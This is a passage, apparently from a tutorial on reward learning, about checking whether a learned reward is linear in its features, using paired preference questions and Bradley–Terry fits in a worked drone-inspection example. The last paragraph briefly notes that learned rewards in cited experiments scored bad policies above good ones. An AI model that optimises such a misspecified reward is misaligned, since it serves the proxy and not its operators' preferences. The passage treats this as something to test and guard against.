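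Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is linear in shared features. The test can fail if those features interact in a way the tester doesn't know about. Suppose the robot's reward is −2x + 3xy, as in objectworld, where x and y are 1 when colours 1 and 2 are present and 0 otherwise. If the tester asks about "colour 1 only" and "colour 2 only", the answers are −2 and 0, so the tester predicts −2 for "both", but the robot's reward there is +1. Asking about "both" as well would reveal the error. Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough without assuming linearity, but only for a tester who can build any environment and observe the robot's entire policy in it.

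### Reading published comparisons

Whether a linear or a non-linear method performs better depends largely on the test. The simulated satellites had rewards that matched the learner's formula, and Levine and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for linear methods, so neither result shows how well a linear reward would work for a typical preference. Levine and colleagues also noted that designers often can't be sure that their features make the reward linear.

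The route data from Google Maps are more informative because nobody wrote the true reward. On these data, a neural network only slightly outperformed a weighted sum of the features. But that result depends on the features Google supplied, so a designer with other features has to run their own test.

### Testing for an interaction

The test starts with two features that the designer suspects. Call them x and y, and suppose each is either absent (0) or present (1). With everything else held fixed, a person answers four questions:

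1. With y absent, is it better to have x or not?
2. With y present, is it better to have x or not?
3. With x absent, is it better to have y or not?
4. With x present, is it better to have y or not?

If the first two answers are opposite, the effect of x reverses, and no weighted sum of x and y fits. The last two answers test y in the same way. Screening all 190 pairs of 20 features takes 400 questions, because each of the 20 questions about one feature on its own is reused for every pair that includes that feature. The screening can still miss a reversal that depends on three features at once, as with the shirt that should match the jacket and trousers.

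If neither effect reverses, these answers can't show whether the features interact, since rescaling might remove the interaction without changing any ranking. The designer then needs graded answers or choices between gambles. For example, the courtyard owner could choose between a 50-50 gamble on dry grass or wet paving and one on wet grass or dry paving. The first averages −0.5 points and the second −2. If the owner needs a bonus of 1.5 points to accept the second gamble, the contrast is −3, twice the size of the bonus.

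The designer should next fit two rewards, one with the product term and one without, and compare them in whole environments left out of the training data. A random split of the questions isn't enough, because it puts the same mix of situations in both sets. The training data must also contain both values of y, or the learner can't estimate the product term's weight.

Another check is to fit the linear reward separately to each environment. A weight that changes sign between environments suggests a reversal, although noise or a correlated feature missing from the model can also cause the change. A stable sign is evidence against a reversal only if the environments differ in the features that might cause one.

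### A worked case

Suppose the security company wants to know whether its drone needs a separate rule for people at fairs. A supervisor says that in a closed yard, a spot with people is more worth inspecting than an empty one, but at a fair it is less worth inspecting. These two answers are enough to indicate that the preference reverses between settings.

To measure it, the company asks operators 200 questions, each a choice between a spot with people and an empty one. Operators choose the spot with people in 157 of the 160 questions about yards and in 2 of the 40 about fairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight on people is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the spot with people.

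| Data | Chose people | Chose empty spot | Weight on people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yards | 157 | 3 | +3.96 | 0.58 |
| Fairs | 2 | 38 | −2.94 | 0.73 |
| Both together | 159 | 41 | +1.36 | 0.18 |

The weight changes sign between the two settings and is at least four standard errors from zero in both. The difference is 3.96 + 2.94 = 6.90, with a standard error of 0.93, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled weight has the smallest standard error in the table, but it is wrong for fairs.

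The company then compares a reward that has one weight on people with a reward that also includes the product of "people present" and "closed yard". If new operators' answers fit the model, the two rewards predict their choices as follows.

| New questions | One weight | With the product |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of yards and fairs | 80% | 98% |
| A new yard | 98% | 98% |
| A new fair | 5% | 95% |

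A test in a new yard would show no difference, and the 80% in the first row could be mistaken for a normal rate of human error. The problem shows up at the new fair. Adding one term fixes it, so the company doesn't need a neural network for this preference. It should still ask about an evening fair and a yard closed by day, in case the operators were responding to darkness.

Finally, the company should let the drone plan flights with the new reward and ask operators to compare them with the flights they would have chosen. The rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments would have failed this check, because they gave higher scores to the bad policies trained on them than to good policies. If the operators reject a flight that the reward scores highly, the differences between that flight and their own choice suggest what to ask about next.
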